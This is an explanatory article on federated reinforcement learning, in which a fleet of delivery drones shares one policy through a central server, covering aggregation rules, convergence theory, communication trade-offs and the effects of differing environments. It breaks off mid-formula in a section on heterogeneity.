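# Federated reinforcement learning: sharing one policy through a central server, and the consequences for safety and reliability

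## What federated reinforcement learning is

In federated reinforcement learning, many machines together learn one policy (a rule for choosing actions) without sharing their raw experience. Each machine, or agent, learns by trial and error in its own environment, then sends what it has learned to a central server as numbers for adjusting a neural network. The server combines the agents' numbers into one policy and sends it back to every agent, and the cycle repeats. The method joins two older ones, reinforcement learning and federated learning, and takes most of its vocabulary from them.

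### Learning from reward

Suppose a firm has five delivery drones, each with its own district of a city. A drone's state at any moment is its position, speed and battery charge, along with what its sensors detect of wind and obstacles. The drone chooses an action, such as a change of thrust or heading. Its state then changes, and it receives a reward, which is a number set by a rule the designers fixed in advance. The rule might give +10 for a delivery, −1 for each minute in the air and −100 for a collision. The drone has to learn from these rewards alone, because nobody tells it which action would have been right. The rewards often come late, as when a short cut past a building site seems safe until a gust arrives three seconds afterwards.

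The standard mathematical model of such an environment is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning Federated Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues, 2025) describes it as having five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule P(s′|s,a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the drone reached that state. Real weather does not quite fit this assumption, so designers try to include enough information in the state for it to hold roughly.

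A trajectory is the ordered record of one flight's states, actions and rewards. Its return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. For example, if γ is 0.9, a three-step flight with rewards −1, −1 and +10 has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2.

A policy, π_θ(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and θ stands for its parameters, the thousands or millions of numbers adjusted during learning to raise the expected return. Policy gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, collect a batch of trajectories by flying a drone with the current θ. They then change θ so that the actions in high-return trajectories become more probable and those in low-return trajectories less probable. The policy uses probabilities because a drone that always took the action it currently favoured would never find out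 that another was better.

Reinforcement learning takes a great deal of practice. *Federated reinforcement learning*, a survey by Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), points out that a single agent can hardly visit every state of its environment. Rare situations are the hardest to learn. If one drone meets a violent crosswind between towers twice a month, five drones together meet it ten times, so each could learn from more encounters if they shared what they learned.

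### One round, three steps

Sending every flight record to one computer and training there raises problems of privacy and network traffic. Flight records contain pictures of people's gardens. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, give medical records as a case where the data is too sensitive to pool, and small connected devices as a case where pooling would take too much network traffic. Federated learning began as a way to address the same two problems in ordinary machine learning, where each phone or hospital holds a set of examples, such as labelled pictures. Each holder receives the model, improves it locally, and sends back only the improvements.

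In federated reinforcement learning, one such cycle is called a round, which Fang and colleagues divide into three steps. The server first sends the current shared policy, represented by the parameters θ, to all or some of the agents. The five drones now have identical networks.

Each drone then uses the shared policy to make, say, forty deliveries in its own district. It computes an update from the forty trajectories, which is the direction in which θ should change to raise the return in that district. In some designs, the drone changes its own copy of θ many times before it reports, and sends the new parameters as its update.

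In the last step, the drones upload their updates and the server combines them using an aggregation rule, the simplest of which is the mean. Suppose the drone in the business district has met the crosswind and its update favours flying wider around towers. After the averaging, the drone in the suburbs also flies a little wider, although it has never met such a wind. The drones have not shared their pictures, positions or rewards. This kind of averaging requires every agent to run a network of the same shape. *FedHQL* (2023) identifies this assumption in the algorithms of its time and tries to remove it.

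Sharing a policy network instead of raw data can reduce or increase traffic, depending on the size of each. In *Federated Transfer Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2019) taught remote-controlled cars to steer around obstacles using a policy network with 60 inputs and three layers of 128 units, or about 41,000 parameters. Each car made a steering decision every quarter of a second, so it acted on about 29,000 distance readings in the two minutes between averagings. Sending those readings would have used less traffic than sending the network, so in a case like this the argument for federation has to rest on privacy. With camera images, sending the network would use far less traffic than sending the data.

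What the rounds aim at has a compact statement. Write Jᵢ(θ) for the expected return of the policy θ in the environment of agent i. The server and its n agents look for the single θ that maximises

J₁(θ) + J₂(θ) + … + Jₙ(θ).

Because the objective is a sum, a change to θ that raises return by 3 points in each of four districts and lowers it by 10 in the fifth counts as an improvement, since the total rises by 2. The drones have the same possible states and actions, but their districts can differ in winds, rewards or where flights begin. The more the districts differ, the more often a change that raises the total lowers the return in one of them.

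### Neighbouring designs

Parallel reinforcement learning also has many agents practising at once. In the version that Fang and colleagues contrast with federated reinforcement learning, the agents send whole trajectories to a central server, which trains the policy itself. But Qi and colleagues write that parallel and distributed methods may collect data, parameters or gradients, and a system that collects gradients sends the same kind of messages as a federated one. They even describe federated reinforcement learning, in its usual form, as parallel reinforcement learning with more security. The two differ more clearly in their assumptions. Parallel methods generally assume that all agents practise in copies of one environment, and they don't provide for keeping experience private. This is harmless inside one company's data centre, but both points become problems for five drones that belong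 to five competing firms.

Sharing a model does not by itself make a fleet federated. AGIBOT's *Learning while Deploying* (2026) describes a robot maker's effort to improve one general-purpose model with the varied experience of a whole fleet. Pooling the robots' trajectories would serve that aim as well as federated updates would.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the agents act in one shared environment. If all five drones used the same narrow air corridor, each drone's situation would depend on what the other four did, and because all of them are learning, each would face an environment that kept changing. The federated setting doesn't have this problem, because a drone in the north of the city cannot disturb one in the south. A real fleet with a common landing pad would be a mixture of the two settings. The useful test is whether one agent's action can change another agent's state.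 Cheruiyot and colleagues classify federated reinforcement learning as the multi-agent case in which agents have a central channel of communication, while Qi and colleagues keep the two separate.

The five drones observe the same kinds of things in different places, which Qi and colleagues call horizontal federation. In vertical federation, the agents observe different things about the same place. *Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhuo, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes two hospitals that share a patient. One has the patient's cardiogram and the other has the electroencephalogram, and only one of them may learn how the treatment turned out. Averaging their networks on a server would make no sense because the inputs mean different things. Instead, each hospital sends the other its network's output, an estimate of the return from each possible treatment, with random noise added to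 hide the details. A small shared network then merges the two outputs into one estimate.

### The shared policy shapes the next round's data

Ordinary federated learning has the same server and three steps but gets its data from a different source. This difference directly affects the consequences an error can have.

In ordinary federated learning, participant i tries to reduce its average error over a dataset Dᵢ that does not depend on the model's parameters. For example, a phone that helps train an image classifier holds a set of photographs. If the shared model gets worse in one round, the photographs don't change, and the same labels help correct the error in the next round. In federated reinforcement learning, the data depends on the shared policy. A drone collects its trajectories by flying with that policy, so the policy parameters θ determine where it goes and what data it learns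 from. The objective Jᵢ(θ) is therefore an average over trajectories drawn from pᵢ(τ|θ), a distribution that depends on θ.

Suppose a corrupted update makes the shared policy treat the riverside route as dangerous when it is safe. All five drones stop flying along the river, so the next round's trajectories contain no riverside rewards that could contradict the mistake, and none of the five updates the server averages corrects it. The opposite mistake is easier to detect but more expensive. If the policy treats a dangerous route as safe, the drones fly it and crash, and the low rewards from those crashes lead to updates that correct the policy.

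Random exploration reduces the first kind of error because a drone will still occasionally try the river, but these flights become rarer as the policy assigns them lower probability. A drone learning alone can make the same error, but federation spreads it to every drone. If the five drones had been learning separately, the other four might still have been flying along the river when one went wrong.

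Many algorithms loosen the link between policy and data by storing older experience and continuing to learn from it. In the work of Liang and colleagues, each car kept its last 2,500 steps, a little over ten minutes of driving, which spanned about five rounds of averaging by the server. A bad shared policy would therefore have displaced the older data only gradually. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy being trained does not affect the data at all, because the agents learn from existing records and collect nothing new during training. *Federated Ensemble-Directed Offline Reinforcement Learning* presents a federated algorithm of this kind and demonstrates it on a mobile robot.

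### Origins and uses

Most of these systems derive from federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues published in 2017 for ordinary machine learning. The first reinforcement learning versions followed in 2019 and had little in common with each other. *FedHQL* and other papers often cite Zhuo and colleagues' January 2019 paper for the idea as a whole, although its two-hospital scheme is vertical and most later work is horizontal. Nadiger and colleagues' work was closer to the drone example. According to Qi and colleagues' summary, they personalised the computer's player in the video game Pong and used federation to shorten the training. Liu and colleagues had robots exchange navigation experience through a cloud server. Liang and colleagues' work on cars appeared in October.

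By 2021 the largest group of applications was in communication networks. In a survey that year, Qi and colleagues describe base stations that learn which content to store close to users, and phones that learn which station to connect to. The survey also covers detecting jamming attacks on drones, managing household electricity and controlling robots. The reference list of *Beyond Easy Clients* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, also includes work on charging electric vehicles and maintaining factory machines. Most of the results in the 2021 survey come from simulations, and the hardware used in the rest is small. For instance, Lim and colleagues used rotary inverted pendulums, laboratory devices in which a motor swings an arm to keep a rod upright. They reported learning performance about 1.2 times that of an earlier study on real devices.

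Claims that federated reinforcement learning is already in general use need checking. Fang and colleagues write that it "has been widely deployed in real-world systems", citing one reference each for robotics, autonomous driving and networks of connected devices. The robotics reference is a 2013 survey of reinforcement learning in that field, published four years before federated averaging. For networks they cite Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), *Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Internet of Things with Decentralized Cooperative Edge Caching*, whose results come from a simulation that replays recorded activity.

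The reference for driving is an experiment with three remote-controlled cars on a fenced indoor track, along with a driving simulator and one PC as the server. The cars started from a policy that the team had already trained in the simulator, because learning from nothing on real cars might have taken too long. The comparison covers about twenty minutes of driving per car. Liang and colleagues report that the average distance from obstacles rose by 27 per cent and that collisions fell by 42 per cent. This is decent evidence that the scheme can work on hardware, but very little evidence of how it would perform in traffic.

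Ordinary federated learning, the older field, is closer to routine use than federated reinforcement learning. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) documents an operational system that trains language models across three laboratories of the US National Nuclear Security Administration. In transport, however, a conference abstract, *Software-Defined Vehicles, Digital Twins, and Connected AI Platforms*, puts most federated learning at the pilot stage. *Benchmarking Federated Learning in Edge Computing Environments* (2026), a review, mentions federated reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicles among applications that will require new model architectures and closer design with the hardware. None of these works describes a federated reinforcement learning system in routine use.

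## How the server turns local learning into one policy

In the simplest case, the update that a drone sends after its forty deliveries is a policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to θ would raise its expected return fastest. The drone can't compute this direction exactly because it doesn't have the probability of a gust at each corner of its district, so it estimates the direction from its flights.

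### What an agent can send

From B trajectories, the estimate is

g = (1/B) Σ Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) · (Gₜ − b(sₜ)),

where the first sum runs over the trajectories and the second over the steps of each one. The formula comes from REINFORCE, an early policy gradient algorithm that Cheruiyot and colleagues set out in their survey. The term ∇ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction that makes the drone's action at step t more probable. Gₜ is the return from that step onwards, and b(sₜ), the baseline, is the return one would have expected from that state. An action that went better than expected therefore becomes more probable, and a disappointing one less so.

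Suppose a drone reaches a fork and its policy has a single parameter θ, which is 0 and makes left and right equally likely. Raising θ favours left, and the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for left and −0.5 for right. The baseline is 4. A flight to the left returns 6 and contributes 0.5 × (6 − 4) = +1. A flight to the right returns 2 and contributes −0.5 × (2 − 4) = +1. Both contributions favour left, and their average, g, is +1. With no baseline the contributions would be +3 and −1, which also average +1 but differ far more. Subtracting a baseline keeps the estimate right on average and makes it less noisy.

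In federated averaging, the drones send new parameters instead of gradients. *Loss- and Reward-Weighting for Efficient Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the standard form, in which the server weights each agent's parameters by its share of the data. *Federated Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2025) gives a simpler version, in which the server takes an unweighted average of the N sets of parameters. Averaging would usually fail if the drones had learned from different random starting points, because the same unit might serve different functions in different networks. The broadcast at the start of each round gives the drones a common starting point.

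Many algorithms train two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the expected return from each state, which can serve as the baseline. According to *FedFormer* (2022), many federated methods average both. *Beyond Easy Clients* follows earlier work in averaging only the actors and leaving each critic with its agent, which also makes the upload smaller. This seems sensible where districts differ, because the same state can lead to a high return in one district and a low one in another. *From Static to Adaptive Defense* (2025), a paper on drone swarms under network attack, averages only part of the policy network, such as the layers that extract features from the input. Each drone then fine-tunes its own copy, so the drones end up with related but different policies.

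Other agents learn values and derive the policy from them. In Q-learning, an agent keeps a table with an entry for every state and action. The entry Q(s,a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the agent moves the entry part of the way towards r + γ·max Q(s′,a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Suppose the entry for turning at the bridge is 5.0, the reward is −1, the best entry in the next state is 8.0 and γ is 0.9. The target is then 6.2, and a step size of 0.5 moves the entry to 5.6.

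*Federated Reinforcement Learning: Linear Speedup under Markovian Sampling* (Khodadadian, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) has the server average such tables entry by entry. A drone acts by picking the action with the highest entry. A plain mean can dilute what one drone has learned. If only one drone has turned at the bridge and its entry has reached 5.6, the other four still send their old 5.0, and the average is 5.12. Salgia and Chi (2024), in *The Sample-Communication Complexity Trade-off in Federated Q-Learning*, credit Woo and colleagues (2023) with a remedy called importance averaging, which gives more weight to agents that have visited an entry more often.

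### One round by hand

When the agents send gradients, the server's step is

θ ← θ + η · AR(g₁, …, gₙ),

where AR is the aggregation rule and η is the step size. Take a policy with only two parameters, θ = (0.20, −0.10), and three drones that send the updates (0.4, 0.1), (0.2, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.1). With the mean as the rule, the server averages the first numbers to get 0.3 and the second numbers to get 0.1. With η = 0.5, it adds (0.15, 0.05) to θ and broadcasts the new shared policy, θ = (0.35, −0.05). The third drone's flights suggested lowering the second parameter, and it now receives a policy in which that parameter has gone up.

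The drones could have taken the step themselves. Starting from the same θ with the same step size, they would have reached (0.40, −0.05), (0.30, 0.05) and (0.35, −0.15), whose mean is again (0.35, −0.05). Averaging parameters after one local step therefore gives the same result as averaging gradients. After two local steps the results generally differ, because each drone computes its second gradient at its own updated parameters, from flights with a slightly different policy.

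The weights can also be unequal. *From Static to Adaptive Defense* makes each agent's weight proportional to its average return over its recent episodes. If the three drones had recently averaged returns of 6, 3 and 1, the weights would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the combined update would be (0.33, 0.14), and θ would become (0.365, −0.03). Giving extra weight to high returns is questionable when some districts are easier than others.

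*FRL-FI* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2022), a study of hardware faults, uses a gentler rule called the smoothing average. After each episode, the server produces a separate set of parameters for every agent. For agent i, it gives a weight of α to the agent's own parameters and (1 − α)/(n − 1) to those of each of the other n − 1 agents. With α = 0.6, each of the three drones above has a weight of 0.6 on its own parameters and 0.2 on those of each of the other two. The first drone's parameters change from (0.40, −0.05) to (0.37, −0.05), the second's from (0.30, 0.05) to (0.33, −0.01), and the third's from (0.35, −0.15) to (0.35, −0.09).

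The mean of the three is still (0.35, −0.05), but every drone's policy is now much closer to it. One smoothing step multiplies each agent's distance from the mean by α − (1 − α)/(n − 1), which is 0.4 here. In the scheme of Wan and colleagues, both weights move towards 1/n during training, so this factor falls to zero and the rule becomes the plain mean. Until then the server has no single shared policy in the strict sense, but each drone keeps more of what it has just learned while all the policies are still poor.

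### Fewer flights for each drone

If the drone in the suburbs flew another forty deliveries with the same θ, it would get a different gradient, because the winds and the policy's random choices would differ. Averaging reduces this noise. When the errors of n agents are independent and of similar size, the variance of their mean is 1/n of the variance of one. Five drones with forty flights each then get an estimate as precise as a single drone would get from two hundred. This is called linear speed-up, meaning that n agents reach a given accuracy with about 1/n of the experience each. A storm over the whole city would weaken the speed-up, because all five gradients would err in the same direction.

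The speed-up took work to prove for reinforcement learning because the samples within one flight are not independent. A drone's position now is close to its position a second ago. Theorists call this Markovian sampling, and earlier proofs of linear speed-up in distributed reinforcement learning had assumed independent samples. *Local Stochastic Approximation* (Doan, 2020) allowed dependent samples and showed that they worsen the error bound by only a logarithmic factor. It assumed that the average update always pulls the parameters towards the solution, with a strength at least proportional to their distance from it. But the bound does not shrink as agents join, so it does not prove a speed-up.

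Khodadadian and colleagues prove one. For federated Q-learning with N agents, each taking T steps of size λ and averaging every K steps, the expected squared error of the table is at most

C₁·c^T/λ + C₂·λτ²/N + C₃·(K − 1)·λ²τ.

The first term is what remains of the initial error, and it shrinks toward zero as T grows because c is below 1. The second term is noise, and it has the number of agents in its denominator. The third comes from the steps agents take without the server, and it vanishes if they average after every step. τ grows only logarithmically as λ shrinks, and the constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ depend on the environment. With a suitably small step size, each agent needs a number of steps proportional to 1/(Nε), up to logarithmic factors, to reduce the squared error to ε.

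The assumptions are strict. All agents must be honest, face the same environment, and have independent randomness. Each agent's sequence of states must be ergodic, meaning it can get from any state to any other and the effect of its starting state fades over time. Every agent must also occasionally try every action in every state, and if even one agent rarely tries a particular action in a particular state, the bound gets worse for all of them. The Q-learning result covers only tables. Khodadadian and colleagues leave out neural networks because combining them with this kind of learning can make training unstable, even for one agent.

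The constants are large too. The number of steps in the Q-learning theorem includes the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁹, which is a billion when γ is 0.9. So the theorem is good evidence for how the amount of experience needed changes with the number of agents, but it doesn't help estimate how long a particular fleet would have to train.

Simulations also show a benefit from adding agents. Wang (2024), in *Federated Learning for Reinforcement Learning and Control*, tested federated policy evaluation, which estimates the returns of a fixed policy, in randomly generated 100-state environments that differed slightly from one another. The agents took ten local steps between averagings, and the error fell as the number of agents rose. Adding agents also raised the reward in CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart. Dal Fabbro, Mitra and Pappas (2023), in *Federated TD Learning over Finite-Rate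 Erasure Channels*, extend the linear speed-up for policy evaluation to links that carry few bits and lose packets, which are closer to what a drone's radio provides.

### How often to average

The communication interval is the amount of local learning between two exchanges with the server. Lengthening it saves bandwidth, since a drone that reports after every fourth batch of flights uploads a quarter as often. But between exchanges, each drone updates its policy from its own noisy estimates and collects its next flight data with the updated policy. The drones' parameters therefore drift apart even if all the districts are identical, and more so if they differ. Doan's error bound grows in proportion to the number of local steps.

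With a small step size, the interval between averaging rounds can be long. In the bound of Khodadadian and colleagues, the error from noise is proportional to λ/N and the error from drift is proportional to Kλ². If the step size λ is about 1/T and the interval K is T/N, both errors are about 1/(NT), so drift is no larger a problem than noise. The agents then need only N averaging rounds in the whole of training, instead of the T rounds needed to average after every step.

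Salgia and Chi study agents that each have a simulator of the same environment, from which they can draw independent samples for every state and action. They prove that adding agents reduces the worst-case error of the usual algorithms only if the number of communication rounds is at least on the order of 1/(1 − γ), up to logarithmic factors, where γ is the discount factor. That is about ten rounds for γ = 0.9 and a hundred for γ = 0.99.

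The cause is the maximum in the Q-learning update. Suppose two routes are both worth 5, but one drone's noisy table lists them as 6 and 4, and another's lists them as 4 and 6. Each drone takes the larger number and estimates that it can get 6 from its current position. Averaging these two estimates later still gives 6, because both are too high. If the server averages the tables first, both routes have a value of 5 and the maximum is correct. The drones therefore have to communicate before the overestimates build up. Policy evaluation has no maximum in its update, and Salgia and Chi cite earlier work showing that averaging once at the end is enough for a linear speed-up in that case.

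The Fed-DVR-Q algorithm matches the lower bound on communication rounds up to logarithmic factors while keeping the full speed-up in samples. The agents first pool a large batch of samples to estimate quite accurately what one update would do to the current table. They then refine the table over further rounds. In each round, every agent draws a fresh batch and computes only the difference between the update of the newest table and the update of the old one. Because both updates use the same samples, much of the noise cancels. Each agent takes one large, steady step per round instead of many small, noisy ones, so there is little drift, and it compresses what it sends.

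In a simulation with five agents and ten million samples per agent, Fed-DVR-Q reached a lower error than an earlier federated algorithm and sent far fewer bits. Salgia and Chi based the environment, which had three states and two actions, on the hard case from their proof. The test therefore confirms the theory but gives little evidence about how the algorithm would perform on drones.

Tables can't be used when the state includes a camera image or a precise position. Liang, Zhang and Xue (2026), in *Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, handle very large state spaces by assuming that d known features describe each state and action, and that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. In their algorithm, Fed-LSVI, each agent sends a d × d matrix and a list of d numbers for each step of an episode. The matrix records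 which features the agent has met, and the list links those features to rewards and later values. The server adds these up, instead of averaging gradients or parameters, and solves a regression. Because the sums over agents equal the sums over the pooled data, the server gets the same answer as if it had all the trajectories, and local drift doesn't arise.

The value of an action at step 19 depends on what the agents expect at step 20, so the server has to finish step 20 and broadcast the result before any agent can compute the numbers for step 19. The server works backwards in this way to step 1, so a round for twenty-step episodes takes twenty exchanges. An agent calls for a round when its new episodes have added enough information to its matrix, so rounds have no fixed schedule and happen less often as knowledge accumulates.

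Liang, Zhang and Xue measure success by regret, the total return that the agents lose during training by not playing the best policy from the first episode. With M agents, d features, H steps per episode and T episodes per agent, they bound regret by √(Md³H⁴T), again up to logarithmic factors. The bound on each agent's share is therefore proportional to √(T/M), and the bound on its average loss per episode to 1/√(MT). Five agents thus reach a given bound on average loss in a fifth of the episodes that one agent would need, which is the same linear speed-up. The number of communication rounds grows only with the logarithm of T. Five agents with ten features and twenty-step episodes need at most about 3,220 rounds for 100,000 episodes each, and ten times as many episodes would raise that limit by only about 660.

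With numbers of this size, Fed-LSVI may not reduce communication in shorter runs because its matrices are large. At 100,000 episodes, the bound allows roughly 32 million transmitted numbers, compared with about 10 million for raw trajectories, counting one number per step. At a million episodes, the bound is about 39 million, compared with 100 million for raw trajectories. The regret bound is also loose. Even without its constants and logarithms, it allows an average loss of about 18 points per episode after 100,000 episodes, when the highest possible return is 20. The main text supports Fed-LSVI with proofs but no experiments, and the proofs assume known linear features, which a deep network doesn't satisfy.

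The interval also affects how long a fault can go uncorrected, but that matters less here than who has to be ready when a round ends.

### When one agent is slow

In a synchronous scheme, the server waits for every agent before it aggregates. If four drones need two hours for their forty deliveries and the fifth, with an old battery, needs five, each round takes five hours. The four faster drones are idle for three of those hours, which wastes 12 of every 25 drone-hours. Fed-LSVI is also synchronous, and all its agents fly the same number of episodes. Each round of twenty-step episodes has twenty exchanges, so one slow connection delays the whole fleet twenty times per round.

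The server can set a deadline instead. If it drops late updates, the shared policy will no longer reflect the fifth drone's district. *Loss- and Reward-Weighting for Efficient Distributed Reinforcement Learning* describes FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that accepts partly finished work. With FedProx, the slow drone could send what it had learned from sixteen deliveries after two hours, though its estimate would be noisier than the others. If the server weights updates by the amount of data, the slow drone's district counts for 9 per cent of the average, compared with 20 per cent under equal weighting.

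In an asynchronous scheme, the server applies each update when it arrives, without waiting for the other drones, and sends the new policy back to that drone alone. But the slow drone's first update arrives after five hours and comes from a policy that is by then eight updates old. It may push the shared policy to fly wider around towers when the other drones' updates have already made that change, so the policy overshoots. A slow drone that sends parameters can do more harm, because averaging them in pulls the shared policy back towards an old version. The slow district also loses influence, because in ten hours the four fast drones send twenty updates and the slow one sends two, which is again 9 per cent of the total. The server can limit the damage by giving old updates less weight, but this reduces the slow district's share even further.

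Existing bounds suggest that asynchronous communication takes more rounds, but they give only a rough idea of how many more. Liang, Zhang and Xue compare earlier algorithms for linear environments in which the agents share their trajectories. In the two without asynchronous communication, the bound on the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of agents. In the asynchronous algorithm of Min and colleagues (2023), it grows with the square of that number. These are upper limits from different proofs, and an asynchronous exchange can involve one agent where a synchronous round involves all of them, so the real difference may be small. Papers on Q-learning use "asynchronous" differently, to mean that an agent updates one table entry at a time as it moves through the environment. The analysis by Khodadadian and colleagues is asynchronous in that sense, although all their agents report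 to the server at the same time.

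## One policy for agents whose environments differ

Khodadadian and colleagues proved their linear speed-up for agents in identical environments, but the five drones fly in five different districts. Environments can differ in their dynamics, rewards or starting states, which is known as environment heterogeneity. For example, the same thrust carries a drone further where the air is calm, one firm may set a reward of −100 for a collision and another −20, and one drone may take off from the harbour and another from a hill. *FedKL* (Xie and Song, 2022) groups dynamics and rewards together because its transition rule gives the next state and the reward jointly. In its examples, two cars of the same model that enter a road by different entrances differ in starting states, and two cars of different models that enter by the same entrance differ in dynamics.

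Agents that differ only in their starting states can share one policy without compromise. A Markov decision process always has a policy that is best from every state, so if two drones share dynamics and rewards, one policy is best for flights from both the harbour and the hill. Learning it may still be slow, since each drone visits only part of the city. When dynamics or rewards differ, the best action in the same state can differ between agents, and then no shared policy is best for all of them. Designers can sometimes remove the conflict by adding an input. With a wind gauge, for example, a gusty bridge and a calm bridge become different states, and one policy can choose a different action in each.

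### The best average can be bad for one agent

Suppose three drones can either fly under a bridge or go round it. Flying under instead of going round raises the return by 1 for two of them and lowers it by 1.5 for the third, and their inputs do not distinguish the three cases. If the shared policy flies under with probability p, the total return changes by p + p − 1.5p = 0.5p, which is largest at p = 1. The optimal shared policy always flies under, so the third drone always loses 1.5. More data and more training rounds only bring the policy closer to this result. A designer who maximised the return of the worst-off drone would choose p = 0, and the other two would each miss out on one point. If each drone had its own policy, the total gain would be 2 instead of 0.5. If the −1.5 represents breaking a safety limit, the limit needs an explicit constraint, because maximising total return will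 favour a policy that breaks it whenever the other drones gain enough.

A compromise can also be poor for everyone. Suppose each of three drones has a different route that is worth 10 to itself and −10 to each of the others, and a fourth route is worth 1 to all three. The fourth route has the highest total, 3, while each of the others totals −10. A shared policy that maximizes the total therefore gives every drone 1, when its own route would have given it 10. Beikmohammadi, Khirirat and Magnússon (2026), in *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, argue that because of this risk, each agent should deploy a policy fitted to its own environment.

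### Averaging parameters is not averaging behaviour

Averaging parameters on the server can also produce a bad policy, even if the districts are identical. Suppose two drones have learned to pass a pillar safely, one on the left and the other on the right. If the steering angle depends linearly on the policy's parameters, and the drones steer at −20 and +20 degrees, the averaged policy steers at 0 degrees, straight into the pillar.

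If the policy instead chooses among left, straight and right, the result depends on each drone's second choice. Such a policy usually gives each action a score and makes the action's probability proportional to e raised to that score, a formula called the softmax. Suppose the first drone's scores for left, straight and right are 4, 2 and −4, and the second drone's are −4, 2 and 4. Each drone alone flies straight 12 per cent of the time. The averaged scores are 0, 2 and 0, which make a drone fly straight 79 per cent of the time. If the drone instead averaged the behaviour, by tossing a coin before each decision to choose which of the two policies to follow, it would still fly straight 12 per cent of the time.

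Now suppose both drones rate flying straight on lowest, with scores of 4, −4 and 2 for the first and 2, −4 and 4 for the second. The averaged scores are 3, −4 and 3, so a drone using them almost never flies at the pillar. It picks a side at random, which is safe as long as it then keeps to that side. In a deep network, the outcome is harder to predict because the hidden layers prevent the scores from averaging this simply.

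Frequent averaging usually stops the drones from forming opposite habits. Both start each round with the same policy, and once that policy leans slightly to the left, both collect more left-hand flights and improve on them. A long communication interval gives each drone time to settle on its own side. *FedGuide* (He and Joshi, 2026) shows the effect of repeated averaging on a toy problem with four peaks of reward spaced evenly around a circle, where each agent has experience from a sector centred on one peak. Averaging four finished solutions would give the centre of the circle, which is five standard deviations from every peak and earns almost nothing. Repeated federated averaging instead took all the agents to a single peak. He and Joshi count this as a failure because the other three solutions disappear, but it would be harmless for the two drones, which need only one side of the pillar.

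Differently scaled inputs can also distort the average. *Personalized Observation Normalization for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Simulation Environments with Heterogeneity* (Pang, Ni and Zhong, 2025) argues that an agent whose inputs vary less than another's needs larger weights to produce outputs with the same spread. Suppose one drone's wind readings vary a tenth as much as another's, so it learns a weight of 10 where the other learns 1. Averaging gives both a weight of 5.5, which nearly halves the first drone's response and multiplies the second's by 5.5.

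Pang and colleagues' remedy is for each agent to rescale its observations by its own running mean and variance, which it never shares. They report faster training and better final performance in simulated robots with altered bodies, and found that using a common mean and variance for all agents made the scaling erratic. The drawback of separate rescaling is that a wind reading of 1 now means "windier than usual here", so the shared policy can no longer tell a wind that is strong for a calm district from one that is strong for a stormy district.

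### What theory guarantees

Jin and colleagues (2022) gave the basic result in *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity*. According to Xie and Song, it shows that tabular Q-learning and policy gradient methods still converge when the environments differ. Pang and colleagues say they converge to a solution for an averaged environment, built from the dynamics of all the agents. *Beyond Easy Clients* adds that the more the environments differ, the further the result is from the optimum.

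Suppose a drone can take a short cut through two narrow gaps, with a reward of 10 at the end, or a safe route with a reward of 4. In one district the wind always lets drones through both gaps, and in the other it never lets them through either. A shared policy that always takes the short cut gets an average reward of 5, which is better than the safe route. But suppose the drones practise from every state and the server averages their Q-tables after each step. The entry for the second gap becomes the average of 10 and 0, which is 5. The entry for the first gap becomes the average of 5 and 0, which is 2.5 (ignoring discounting). This is less than 4, so the shared policy takes the safe route. The error arises because the averaging treats each gap as if it independently let a drone through half the time, when in the real districts a drone that has passed the first gap is certain to pass the second.

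The error shrinks quickly as the districts become more alike. If a drone gets through each gap with probability 0.8 in one district and 0.6 in the other, the short cut's true average is 5.0 and the averaged table gives 4.9, so the choice is correct. In this example the error is 10 times the variance of the probability between districts, or 2.5 points in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

Policy gradient methods have the same kind of limit. *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (Labbi, Mangold and colleagues, 2026) analyses them for softmax policies. Beikmohammadi and colleagues class its result among guarantees that hold after a finite amount of training, but only up to a gap that is caused by heterogeneity and that, they write, doesn't vanish. They also list an exception, a federated natural policy gradient method with a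 guarantee of reaching the global optimum, which applies in the tabular setting and to an objective with an added reward for randomness. Even a method with no such gap would leave the third drone at the bridge with its loss of 1.5, because the optimal shared policy itself produces that loss.

### Staying close to the shared policy

Xie and Song worked out when one agent's local training can help the others. They start from the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in a given state. For each agent, they compare its own table of advantages with the fleet's average table, which gives more weight to agents that visit a state more often. The size of the difference is the agent's level of heterogeneity, h. They prove that local training can improve the fleet's total performance only if h is smaller than the size of the agent's own table.

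Suppose the shared policy cuts under the bridge half the time. The advantage of cutting under is then 6/12 for each of the first two drones and −9/12 for the third, so the fleet's average is 1/12. The first two drones' advantages each differ from that average by 5/12, which is less than their own size of 6/12, so their training can help. The third drone's advantage differs from it by 10/12, which is more than its own size of 9/12, and its training works against the fleet's total.

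If the condition holds, the improvement still carries over only when the local policy stays near the shared one. Xie and Song prove that

average advantage over all agents ≥ the agent's own advantage − 2·h·d,

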